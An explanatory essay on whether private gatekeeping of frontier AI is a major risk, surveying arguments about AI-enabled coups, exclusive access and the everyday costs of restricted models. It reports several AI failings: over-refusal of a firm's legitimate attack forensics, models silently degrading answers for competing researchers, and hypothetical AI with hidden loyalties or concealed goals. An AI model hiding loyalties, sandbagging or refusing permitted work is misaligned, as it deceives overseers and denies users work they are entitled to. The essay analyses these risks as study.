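# Is private control over access to transformative technology itself a major risk?

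## What private control over access means

On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that it had trained Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

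Anthropic said it limited access for safety, because the skill that lets a defender find a flaw also lets an attacker exploit it. This also let one company decide which banks and software makers got an early look at their own weaknesses. Some people consider this power a danger in itself, and some of them think it could be more dangerous than anything the technology does directly. Others answer that someone will be in the lead, and that it is better for this to be a careful company than a careless one.

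### The terms

A transformative technology changes the economy and the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution. The idea comes from the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, whose *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defined transformative AI by comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Because that comparison leaves so much to judgment, he added three more specific tests. AI would probably qualify if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing another technology that drives such a change. It would also qualify if it could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, at roughly the cost of hiring people. The third test covers surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI that drives the change by itself, so a system could be transformative while lacking most human abilities.

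Current AI falls short of the jobs test, but the gap is shrinking fast. On the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 17.9% for the company's Fable 5.1 model and 41.3% for its successor, Fable 5.2.

A gatekeeper is whoever decides who may use a technology, for what purpose and on what terms. Control is private when the gatekeeper is a company, which answers to its owners and to the law but not to voters. Governments can also be gatekeepers, alone or jointly with companies. For example, after the US government placed export controls on a later Mythos model, Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations only once the government approved.

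Direct harms come from the technology in use: misuse by outsiders, accidents, and AI systems escaping human control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classifies these harms as malicious use and malfunctions. California's frontier AI law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), addresses much the same harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision, or a model evading the control of its developer or user, so the definition does not cover concentrated power.

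The same law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A fixed number like that goes out of date quickly (the law requires a yearly review of the definition from 2027), so "frontier model" is better understood as a label for whichever AI models are the most capable at a given time.

Developers can give people access to such a model in very different ways. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model. With open weights, the developer publishes them and permanently gives up control over access, since nobody can recall copies that others have already made. (Open source is a stricter standard that also requires such things as code, documentation and training data, though people disagree about exactly which.) Under restricted release, only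 users chosen by the developer or a government get access. Most commercial AI falls between the two. Anyone may pay to use it, but the model stays on the company's computers, where the company can refuse a request or close an account.

Companies that control access to a technology can restrict what people use it for, as well as who can use it. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. The general public gets Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos.

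### Market share, access and exclusive use

People who worry about "concentration" in AI often run together three things that come apart in practice.

A company with a large market share has money and influence, but it may have very little power to deny anyone access, because a customer it refuses can go to a competitor. On one test of business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%. A firm that Anthropic turned away could use Gemini instead and lose almost nothing on that kind of work.

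Control over access depends on the lack of a substitute, not on market share. In April 2026 only a few dozen organisations used Mythos Preview, a negligible customer base for a software product, but Anthropic had complete control over who could use it. That control mattered to the extent that no other available model could do the same work.

Another form of control is exclusive use, in which the developer or one favoured client uses a capability that nobody else has. Every new model goes through a period like this between the end of training and its release. During that period, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company set about getting them fixed, but for a while it knew of ways to break into computers that the software's makers did not know about, and a less scrupulous owner could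 have kept those flaws secret.

The distinction matters because worries about high prices are about market share, while worries about unfair refusals are about control over access. The most alarming scenarios, in which a company uses AI to overpower its rivals or a government, require the company to have exclusive use of something powerful for long enough to matter. How long a company can keep such a lead is a contested factual question.

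### Few companies, and few people inside them

At the end of 2026, the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest models on sale to the public. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models in the United States. In China, the main developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu AI, several of which publish their models' weights.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers in the United States and 15% in China. *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (Global Issues, 2026) gives the panel's count of models as 59 from American institutions, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from everywhere else. Private companies produced 91% of notable models. Any control over access to frontier models therefore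 falls to companies by default, without anyone having to decide that it should.

There are so few frontier developers mostly because training is expensive. Under Californian law, the minimum for a frontier model is 10^26 training operations. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second, about what a single high-end AI chip of recent years can manage, would need some 3,200 years to reach that threshold. Thirty thousand such chips running at full speed would need between five and six weeks. This leaves out failed runs, experiments, electricity and the building to put the chips in. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres.

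A developer needs more than money, since a small number of countries control critical inputs to the supply chain for AI chips. Few people have managed a training run of this size, and the leading companies already employ many of them. The United Nations panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise even to assess the most capable models, which is surely easier than building one. The panel also points to economies of scale. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers, so the biggest seller can afford the biggest next model.

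Control can also be concentrated inside a company, depending on how many people there can use the newest model without limits and who would notice if they misused it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by the safety group Apollo Research, describes a hypothetical company in which one executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the next system before anyone else. Without oversight, some of them could begin to use it to consolidate power. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, any of whom might refuse or talk. The worry is that advanced AI could do much of their work.

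These two kinds of concentration can occur separately. A market could have ten rival developers, each with half a dozen insiders who can use the best model with no record of what they ask it. An economist would call that market healthy, but it would contain ten small groups able to do what Apollo Research describes. Their rivalry would help somewhat, since each group would face nine others with similar tools. Alternatively, a single developer could log every internal query and let outsiders inspect the logs. It would be a monopoly, and probably a bad one in several respects, but its staff would find it difficult to plot in secret. The two problems therefore need separate remedies, such as breaking up companies to address monopoly and requiring audit logs to address unsupervised insiders.

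Existing law only partly covers what happens inside companies. In AGORA's text of the Californian act, a developer must publish a transparency report only when it "deploys" a model, meaning that it makes the model available to a third party. For models in internal use, a large developer must send the state a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months, and this summary is exempt from the state's public records act. This is real oversight, but it covers only catastrophic risk as the act defines it. If a handful of employees used a model to gather political influence, their use of it would fall outside this oversight unless it also risked one of the harms the act lists.

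### Three strengths of the claim

"Private control over access is a major risk" can mean at least three things, and much confusion comes from defending one with evidence for another. The glossary by Bengio and colleagues defines a risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, and a risk factor as a condition that can make harm more likely or more severe. One of its examples of a risk factor is poor cybersecurity, which hurts nobody by itself but makes it easier for malicious people to get hold of an AI system.

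The weak claim is that private control is a risk factor, meaning that it makes other harms worse. Judging by its subtitle, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes a version of this claim, that restricting access to AI models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. This could happen, for example, if defenders without approved access lack the best tools while attackers get around the restriction.

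The middle claim is that private control is a serious risk of its own. On this view, the operators of AI systems could cause serious harm even if no outsider misused the technology, nothing malfunctioned and every system did what they asked. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists power concentration as a separate risk, distinct from "risk amplifiers" such as competitive pressure and corporate indifference, which make every other risk worse. The United Nations panel warns that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture", but it does not rank this danger against others.

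The strong claim is that private control is a greater risk than the direct harms. People come close to this claim more often than they assert it. The podcast episode AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) introduces coups as a risk that "could be comparably important" to misalignment, the danger that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. This falls short of the strong claim because it suggests comparable rather than greater importance, and because it leaves out other direct harms, such as misuse by outsiders.

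Evidence for the weak claim does not establish the strong one. Suppose researchers found that hospitals left off a restricted-release list suffered twice as many break-ins as similar hospitals on it. That would be good evidence that gatekeeping makes other harms worse. But the break-ins are misuse by outsiders, which is a direct harm, and the finding would not show whether the gatekeeper is a threat. If the extra break-ins count against the gatekeeper because wider access would have prevented them, then the attacks that the restriction prevented must count in its favor, and the strong claim has to rest on the net figure.

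Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step on a path to catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path. They are mainly concerned with extinction and the permanent loss of human control over the future, but the same reasoning applies to private control over access. For gatekeeping to end in disaster, a company has to get well ahead, keep the capability to itself and use it against other people, and courts, governments and rivals have to fail to stop it. For the very worst outcomes, the result also has to be irreversible. The figures on supercomputers are relevant to the early steps but provide very little evidence about the later ones.

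The strong claim is still defensible. Grey and Segerie count a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk, in the same class as human extinction. If that is right, the worst cases of gatekeeping and the worst direct harms are similarly severe, and comparing them depends largely on how likely each is. There is no track record from which to estimate either probability.

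### Where people disagree

The online textbook AI Safety Book describes a basic trade-off. Wide access to powerful AI raises the risk of misuse from below, because some of the people who gain access will use it to do harm, while tight control raises the risk of misuse from above, by officials and elites. Few people deny that both risks exist, but they disagree about which is more worrying and what can be done about it.

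Some people most fear that a leading company, or a few people inside it, could seize power by taking control of a state without legitimate authority. Other critics think a gatekeeper does harm even without a coup, when it decides who gets useful tools and who may check its claims about them. People who disagree with both groups defend a careful leader, meaning a developer that is ahead of its rivals and gives up speed or profit for safety. They argue that if it held back, a less careful company would take its place. Still others want no single company or government to control decisions about access.

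## The view that a leading company could seize power

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra makes the clearest short case for this fear in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026). She argues that the leading AI developer could get so far ahead that police forces, armies and rival companies could no longer defend themselves against its systems. She focuses more on what a company might become able to do than on which company would want to do it.

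### How a lead could become power over the state

The argument starts with defence. Cotra thinks people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. This has already happened in software, where developers now need models like Mythos Preview to find and patch flaws in time. She expects other fields to follow. Auditors may need AI to catch fraud that AI commits at great speed and volume, and readers may need it to filter out propaganda. If drones could hunt down anyone anywhere, police might need drones and AI surveillance of their own. Eventually every army would depend on AI to defend against other armies' AI.

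This dependence does not favour any one company as long as several companies sell systems of about the same quality, because a government can use one firm's AI to check another's. Cotra thinks this is roughly the situation now. She calls ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeable, and says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years.

The balance between AI companies could change quickly once AI does most of the work of AI research. Better AI would then speed up the research that produces still better AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and AI would progress far more in a few months than it does today. Cotra sees a good chance that a company with a lead of a few months at that point would soon have AI vastly more powerful than anyone else's. Ordinary institutions and rival AI systems might then be useless against it.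 In her example, the leading AI is Claude, and people would have to rely on Claude itself for protection from it.

The company could use this position in two ways. It could sell its systems to the state, and the police and the army would then depend on a single supplier. Cotra says that if the company had trained those systems to serve its own values or its chief executive, the effect would be like having foreign double agents run the government. Or the company could keep its best AI for itself, which would give it a huge research staff that nobody else could hire. She thinks it could plausibly develop weapons that threatened the US military.

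Different things would have to go wrong for each of these outcomes. A company that sells to the state gains this kind of power only if officials install its systems throughout the police and the army without being able to check them, which they would have to do openly and over some time. A company that keeps its best systems to itself needs no customers in government, but it has to turn software into physical force.

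### What a six-month lead is worth

Much of Cotra's argument rests on how AI could widen a company's lead. Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B when AI makes A's research ten times faster. B continues at the ordinary pace for six months, until it reaches the point at which A sped up. In that time, A makes five years' worth of ordinary progress. For scale, ChatGPT did not exist five years before Cotra wrote. B is still six months behind on the calendar, but the gap in capability has grown tenfold.

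The factor of ten is only an illustration, though some researchers expect at least that much. The research group Forethought argues in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI that can do the work of human researchers would probably compress decades of development into years or months.

The result depends heavily on when B speeds up too. Here is where the two companies would stand one year after A's research becomes ten times faster:

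| When B's research also becomes ten times faster | A's lead, in years of progress at the old pace | Time B needs to reach A's present level |
|---|---|---|
| At the same moment as A's | 0.5 | about 18 days |
| Six months later, when B reaches the level at which A sped up | 5 | six months |
| Never | 9.5 | nine and a half years |

Cotra's argument fits the middle row, where B follows the same path as A, six months behind. If the pace kept rising, the gap in progress would keep growing even though B stayed six months behind on the calendar. Suppose A's research runs at ten times the old speed for six months, twenty times for the next six, and forty times for the six after that. The gap, measured in years of progress at the old speed, would be five years after six months, ten after a year and twenty after eighteen months.

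The last column shows how long A has each new capability to itself, which matters as much as the gap. Six months of exclusive use is a long time for breaking into computers but a short time for building factories. If A needed years to turn its advantage into weapons, B would long since have acquired the capabilities A started with, though A would have newer ones by then.

The top row describes a world in which the speed-up spreads to everyone at once. That could happen if A sold its best model to its rivals, or if most of the ideas behind the progress were public. In 2019, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one group could gain the ability to dominate the world even if AI progress took years. He withdrew a central part of that argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) because he came to think the speed-up might spread to everyone. He had confused a lead measured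 in unshared ideas with a lead measured in time.

Kokotajlo compares the leader and a rival to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If the leader makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and takes the other 90% from work that anyone can use, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them then grows only slightly, while the gap in time shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo reckons that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century.

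He still thought a single corporation would probably be able to seize power if it were doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research when a multi-year acceleration began. So a small lead in time is dangerous mainly when the leader produces a large share of the progress and keeps it private. Whether any real company could do that is an empirical question.

### Why rulers have needed other people

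In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) try to explain how a lead in capability could become political power. They begin by observing that even dictators need other people to fight, run the ministries and keep the economy going, and that any of these people can refuse. Soldiers' reluctance to obey illegal orders has been one of the main protections against coups in established democracies.

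Tom Davidson, the report's lead author, explained this in more detail on AXRP, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. The book argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to believe it will succeed. Few of them want to fight their own comrades, so most join whichever side seems to have won already. A small part of an army can therefore take a country. Holding it is harder, and Davidson mentions a case in Ghana in which soldiers who had taken power met such widespread discontent that they eventually handed it back to a more democratic government.

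If AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and employees, a plotter would need fewer people to seize power, and strikes and civil disobedience would be less of a threat to a government whose machines kept working. The new ruler could later replace even the allies who had helped. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think such a ruler might stay in power indefinitely. That would be an extreme case of entrenchment, meaning power that the people subject to it can no longer remove or correct.

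The report identifies three risk factors, one of which is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. A general or chief executive has to earn the loyalty of human staff and can lose it, but AI staff could be built to obey one person. This could happen without anyone plotting it. A company might train the AI systems that do its engineering to follow any legal instruction, because further ethical limits would slow the work, and might not notice that some legal instructions could prepare the way for a coup.

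AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, working normally for the institution that bought them while secretly serving someone else. According to the report, executives at leading AI companies are the people most likely to arrange this. Researchers have already trained models that conceal a goal until they get a chance to act on it, so the basic idea is sound. In 2025, however, this sort of deception was still crude and easy to discover, and the report concedes that it would have been hard to give a prominent model a hidden loyalty without colleagues noticing.

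The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to AI that outperforms human experts at tasks like strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons design. Different groups could hold one another in check if everyone had such systems, but a few people with sole access would have an advantage that no faction in a modern democracy has had. Exclusive access could be dangerous even before a state's government and army use AI widely, which is when loyal AI staff and hidden loyalties mainly become a threat.

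Each of these makes the others easier to bring about. AI staff who answer only to a chief executive would not object to giving the next generation of systems a hidden loyalty to that executive. Exclusive access to the best AI would let the executive conceal that loyalty from auditors with weaker tools and get advice on persuading governments to adopt the systems. Hidden loyalties would then widen the gap in access, because the compromised systems could work at full strength for the executive and hold back for everyone else. On this view, the combined danger is therefore greater than it would be if the three were independent.

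### How executives could get access that their staff lack

Private control over access matters most in the report's discussion of AI companies' internal workings. In 2025, many employees of AI developers could use new models with few safeguards, and the public got a more restricted version some months later. A fair number of people therefore knew what the newest systems could do. The report gives two reasons to expect this to change.

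As models become more dangerous, companies will have good safety reasons for letting fewer people use them, including fewer of their own staff. The same rules may not bind the chief executive, who could ask for unrestricted and unmonitored use, arguing that it would save time or reduce legal liability. Employees would find it hard to refuse. Senior people also influence how a company divides its computing power, so they could run more copies of the best model than anyone else.

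Automating AI research could also help a company's leaders seize power. Researchers have access to the newest models largely because they need them to build the next ones. If AI did that work, the company would no longer have to give those people access, or employ them at all. A handful of executives could then direct a vast AI workforce without colleagues watching, and might be able to hide how capable it was. When the report came out, no law required developers to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. California's risk summaries do not provide that disclosure, because the public has no right to see them.

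In this account, sensible precautions create much of the risk. A company that restricted access to a dangerous model to keep it from terrorists would also leave fewer people able to notice what its executives did with it. That does not make the precaution wrong, but a rule limiting access would be much safer if it also applied to the chief executive.

### Several companies and obedient AI

Davidson and his co-authors think the risk is significantly higher with a single dominant developer, but that executives or officials could still exploit their positions if several companies had similar abilities. Not every system would need a hidden loyalty. On AXRP, Davidson suggested that it might be enough for 10% of military AI systems to be secretly loyal to a plotter, if the other 90% were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

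This reply supports the report's argument better than it supports Cotra's. Her argument requires a leader whose systems no one else's AI can resist, which would not be the case if the leader had a close rival. Competition also considerably reduces the danger the report describes. Davidson himself thinks two separate developers would provide much of the protection, since each could audit the other's models for hidden loyalties. An army could also let one company's AI control a robot and give the other company's AI the power to shut it down. With several developers, the remaining danger comes mostly from customers who skip such checks.

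The argument also doesn't require AI to escape human control. If engineers learned to make AI do exactly what its operator wants, they would solve misalignment, but they would also give a would-be dictator an ideal subordinate. If they only believed they had succeeded, a coup might still work, and the misaligned systems could later take power from the dictator. Obvious misalignment would make a coup less likely, because few people would trust their plans to AI visibly out of control. Cotra also worries that misaligned military systems on opposing sides might cooperate against both governments, but she considers heavy dependence on AI extremely precarious even without that.

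### A chief executive's warning about AI companies

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, shares some of this concern. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. One danger he considers is that whoever built and controlled this country, such as a dictator or a rogue corporate actor, might use it to dominate the world.

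According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei's essay ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the actor most to fear, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other autocracies, and AI companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's reasons for including companies, though he admits that doing so is awkward for someone in his job. He says AI companies control large data centres, train the frontier models and know best how to use them. Some are also in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, and he warns that a company could use its products to "brainwash" them. He wants AI companies to face a lot of scrutiny.

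In a podcast interview a month later, he said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in the industry, which he said had come about almost overnight and almost by accident (Fortune, 2026). He also said that chance had played a large part in who ended up leading these companies.

Amodei's warning carries some weight because he has so much to lose from regulation. His ranking of AI companies below states is weaker evidence, since it also suits Anthropic's position. He opposes selling advanced chips to China, and his company supplies AI to American intelligence and defence agencies, so he has reasons to see states, and China in particular, as the greater threat. Mowshowitz called the low ranking of AI companies "curious".

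Amodei's example also differs from Cotra's in that a company with a great many users could influence their opinions without having a technical lead. Users who noticed this influence and disliked it could switch to another chatbot, so this route would be slower and easier to resist than one that relied on exclusive access to superior AI.

### What could stop a company

An AI company has no soldiers to help it seize power. Arms makers have long had powerful weapons, but Davidson told AXRP that he knew of none that had used them to stage a coup. He explained that weapons need people to operate them, whom armies train to respect the law, and that governments buy from several suppliers, which would all have to join the plot. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers, and a dominant AI developer might end up designing the systems for every supplier. That is a fair answer, but no such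 army exists yet, and governments can still decide whether to build one in that form.

Even with such an army in place, a company would find it harder than a president to seize power. A head of state can openly demand that military AI obey the commander-in-chief and may have a legal argument for it. A company would have to keep its influence secret, perhaps for years. Davidson points out that someone might invent a better test long afterwards, run it on a stored copy of an old model and expose the scheme. An automated army would also contain hundreds of systems controlling different equipment, and military staff who already worry about Chinese sabotage would be checking them. He thinks secretly controlling all of them might be impossible.

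The coups report includes a scenario in which a company makes its own weapons instead of relying on the state's, after its AI has taken over much of industry. Davidson was more doubtful in the interview. He was discussing a head of state who had exclusive access to the best AI but no loyal systems in the army, which is a stronger starting position than a company's. He said it was unclear whether a coup could succeed in that case, and that it depended on more speculative claims about what superintelligent AI could build.

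Historical precedents are of limited use. According to Davidson, companies that have staged coups were normally rich American firms operating in very poor countries. The East India Company ruled much of India, but it had its own army. Kokotajlo reports that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought a major nation could gain a decisive lead but did not think a corporation could. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a corporation taking over the US government from within, through lobbying and activism helped by advanced technology, and perhaps some dirty tricks, rather than going to war with it. This is easier to believe than a private war, but it is also harder to distinguish from ordinary corporate influence, and it would leave elections and courts in place for at least part of the time.

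Courts have a lot of power over a company, because it depends on the law for its contracts, bank accounts and ownership of its data centres. But lawsuits are slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge did not rule that Google had broken the law until August 2024. A six-month lead in a period of very fast progress would be over long before such a case ended. A judge can issue an emergency order within days, but only if someone knows there is something to stop. Court orders also need people to enforce them. If the police already depended on the company's AI, as in Cotra's first outcome, a ruling against the company might come too late to matter, so courts are much better protection before that dependence sets in.

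Staff are probably the best protection at present. Employees of AI companies have friends elsewhere, change jobs and talk, and Davidson agrees that asking them to keep quiet about a coup would backfire. He argues that automation could remove the people who might object. But a company would have to replace its researchers, its security staff and most of its engineers to be sure that no one would speak up, and outsiders would probably notice. The protection would weaken gradually, and governments would have some warning.

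Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised another obstacle. A company that managed to give its AI a hidden loyalty would have shown that AI can hide its goals, and its executives ought to wonder whether the AI was also hiding goals from them. Filan thought that even a one-in-twenty chance of this should deter people who already have comfortable lives. Davidson was not convinced, because the company might have far better tests than outsiders do and might already have decided that the system was safe enough to sell. But he conceded that a plotter would want to get the company's AI into the army faster than its rivals', and that executives who took misalignment seriously would hesitate to do that.

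The state could also act first. Linch, a reader who commented on Cotra's essay, thought partial or full nationalisation much more likely than a company overpowering the government. In this scenario, the executive branch would control which models companies released and much of what those models were trained to value. The US export controls on a Mythos model are some evidence that governments act early, and a government that can impose such controls is far from powerless against a company.

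Nationalisation would still leave a few people with exclusive access that they could misuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that merging AI development into one government project could increase the risk of a coup, because no independent developer could then check its work. If governments usually step in before companies become too strong, however, the main threat comes from presidents and generals, and private control is dangerous chiefly because companies develop technology that those leaders could take over.

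Davidson told Filan that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10%, roughly the same as his figure for a takeover by AI itself, and called the number "very made up". He thought it likely that a few companies would develop superintelligent AI and that their leaders would try to increase their influence somewhat. He was less sure that an executive would take a really outrageous step, or that the plan would work if one did. If each of those had a 40% chance, the chance of both would be 16%. He wondered whether his estimate should be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or a head of state. He did not say how much of the 10% belonged to companies, but the technical obstacles he described mostly apply to them.

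## The view that gatekeeping does harm even if nobody seizes power

The obstacles that make a corporate coup unlikely don't stop a company from refusing a customer, changing its terms or closing an account. Some critics object to this everyday power itself. They think private gatekeeping harms people even when it works as the company intended and every executive is honest.

### From Howard's essay to the open-weights letter

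Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made an early version of the case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He attacked a proposal for laws requiring developers of the most capable models to meet safety standards and perhaps obtain licences. Many of the people who wrote the proposal had links to OpenAI or Google.

Howard thought that because these models are general-purpose tools, nobody can guarantee that they will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee it of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to keep the public away from the model itself and allow them only a narrow service such as ChatGPT. Staff at the few approved companies would still have the full model. They could retrain it for any purpose, study its internal workings and use it to build a better one, so their advantage would grow. Governments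 would know less about the technology than the companies they regulated. And if most of what people read and wrote passed through one company's secret model, that company could censor whatever it chose and shape what people believed.

Howard also thought such control would fail, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. Thieves could copy the weights, and a rich organisation could train its own model for about $100 million. He concluded that criminals, large companies and governments would end up with the full technology while law-abiding people went without. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, now puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. Far fewer organisations can afford that, which makes control more workable than Howard expected and the concentration he feared more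 severe.

He made a weaker argument when he claimed that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it had not yet released one of the models that broke in.

Companies have since restricted their best models without any licensing law requiring it, and the critics who came after Howard mostly object to the companies' own choices. Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and he does not want openness regardless of the risks. But he objects that the field is drifting towards a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can work on the best systems only if a few companies let them. He contrasts this with the early internet, which telecommunications and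 computing firms had every incentive to close off, but whose basic technology people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed so that anyone could build on it. Konwinski thinks many leaders of AI companies are thoughtful people, but "good intentions are not a governance system". He proposes a research commons with its own computing power and access to the best models, paid for by governments, philanthropists and companies.

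The objection became an industry campaign in July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the trigger was Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot that came close to the best American ones. Some US officials wanted to restrict Chinese models in response. On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and groups published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging officials not to restrict open weights. OpenAI and Google signed within days, and by August 3 the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX, but Anthropic did not sign.

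The signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Customers who can download a model keep control of their data and avoid being tied to one supplier. Many signatories would also profit from open models. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* points out that Nvidia sells chips to everyone, and that Meta and Mistral build open models. Anthropic has a commercial reason not to sign, since open models compete with what it sells. The list of signatories is therefore poor evidence about who is right.

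Signing the letter did not commit anyone to publish a model. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said it would be "very, very bad" if a single company or government controlled AI, according to News Anyway. In August 2026 he added that fear of AI escaping human control could lead people to give up too much liberty for safety (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). OpenAI released two smaller open-weight models in 2025, but its most powerful models are closed, and it has limited its specialised cybersecurity model to selected users, much as Anthropic did with Mythos. Altman could reply that selling a model cheaply to almost everyone spreads the benefits, whoever holds the weights. That is a fair point, but OpenAI would still decide who may use the model and on what terms, which is what Howard and Konwinski object to.

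### What it costs the people outside

A customer who depends on a company's model can lose it overnight. At 5:21 pm on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, it switched both models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls less than three weeks later, according to *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026). Officials made this decision and Anthropic disagreed with it, but the order could take effect in an evening because the models ran only on computers that Anthropic controlled. Customers with the weights on their own machines could have kept working.

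A supplier's safeguards can also block a customer's legitimate work in an emergency. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, it needed AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The commercial models it tried first, which Fortune identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face says it switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and finished in hours what would usually take days. The company adds that this is no argument against safeguards, and advises others to have a model of their own ready before an emergency. The refusal did little damage because a substitute existed. A small firm without the hardware or staff to run a large model would have fared worse.

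Private rules can be hard to contest. In April 2026, the Argentine financial company Belo lost more than 60 Claude accounts at once. NDTV reports that Anthropic cited policy violations without saying which terms Belo had broken, and that Belo's chief technology officer complained that he could appeal only through a web form. Anthropic later restored the accounts. According to Tom's Hardware, the only apparent explanation was a false positive, probably from an automated system. Anthropic's own staff review appeals, so the same company writes the rules, applies them and judges complaints. A firm that has built its daily work around one model cannot replace it as easily as a shopper barred by mistake can go to another shop.

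Restrictions also give an advantage to the firms that get access. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that by late May 2026 a small group of American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model. They reportedly used the model only to improve their security. If a later model were as good at product research or cutting costs as this one was at security, a similar head start would put their competitors at a disadvantage only because a supplier had not given them access.

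Researchers can lose out in the same way. Anthropic introduced a policy with Fable 5 that let the model silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to develop competing AI. After researchers protested, the company said it would make these limits visible, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. That addressed the secrecy, but Anthropic would still choose which AI research its best model helped with, including research that competes with its own. Konwinski's main criticism was that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

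Finally, gatekeeping makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's claims. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, warns that university researchers without industrial-scale computing power may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier systems. The European Union's code of practice asks developers to give professional testers "appropriate access" but does not define the term, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI. Some security researchers do not know what kind of access they have received.

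In the dispute over Fable 5, for example, Anthropic said government and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. US officials nonetheless believed that someone had found a way round them. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. After the company switched Fable off, independent researchers could not run the model to check who was right.

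### Pettit, Anderson and the kindly master

Better management could prevent many of these harms, but the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom explains why someone might still object to a gatekeeper that made no mistakes. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit considers a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. Pettit thinks this slave is plainly unfree, so freedom must mean more than nobody getting in your way. The master could still interfere at any time, and the slave has to keep him happy. For Pettit, a person is unfree, or dominated, when someone else can interfere in their choices at will and nothing forces the other person to take their interests into account.

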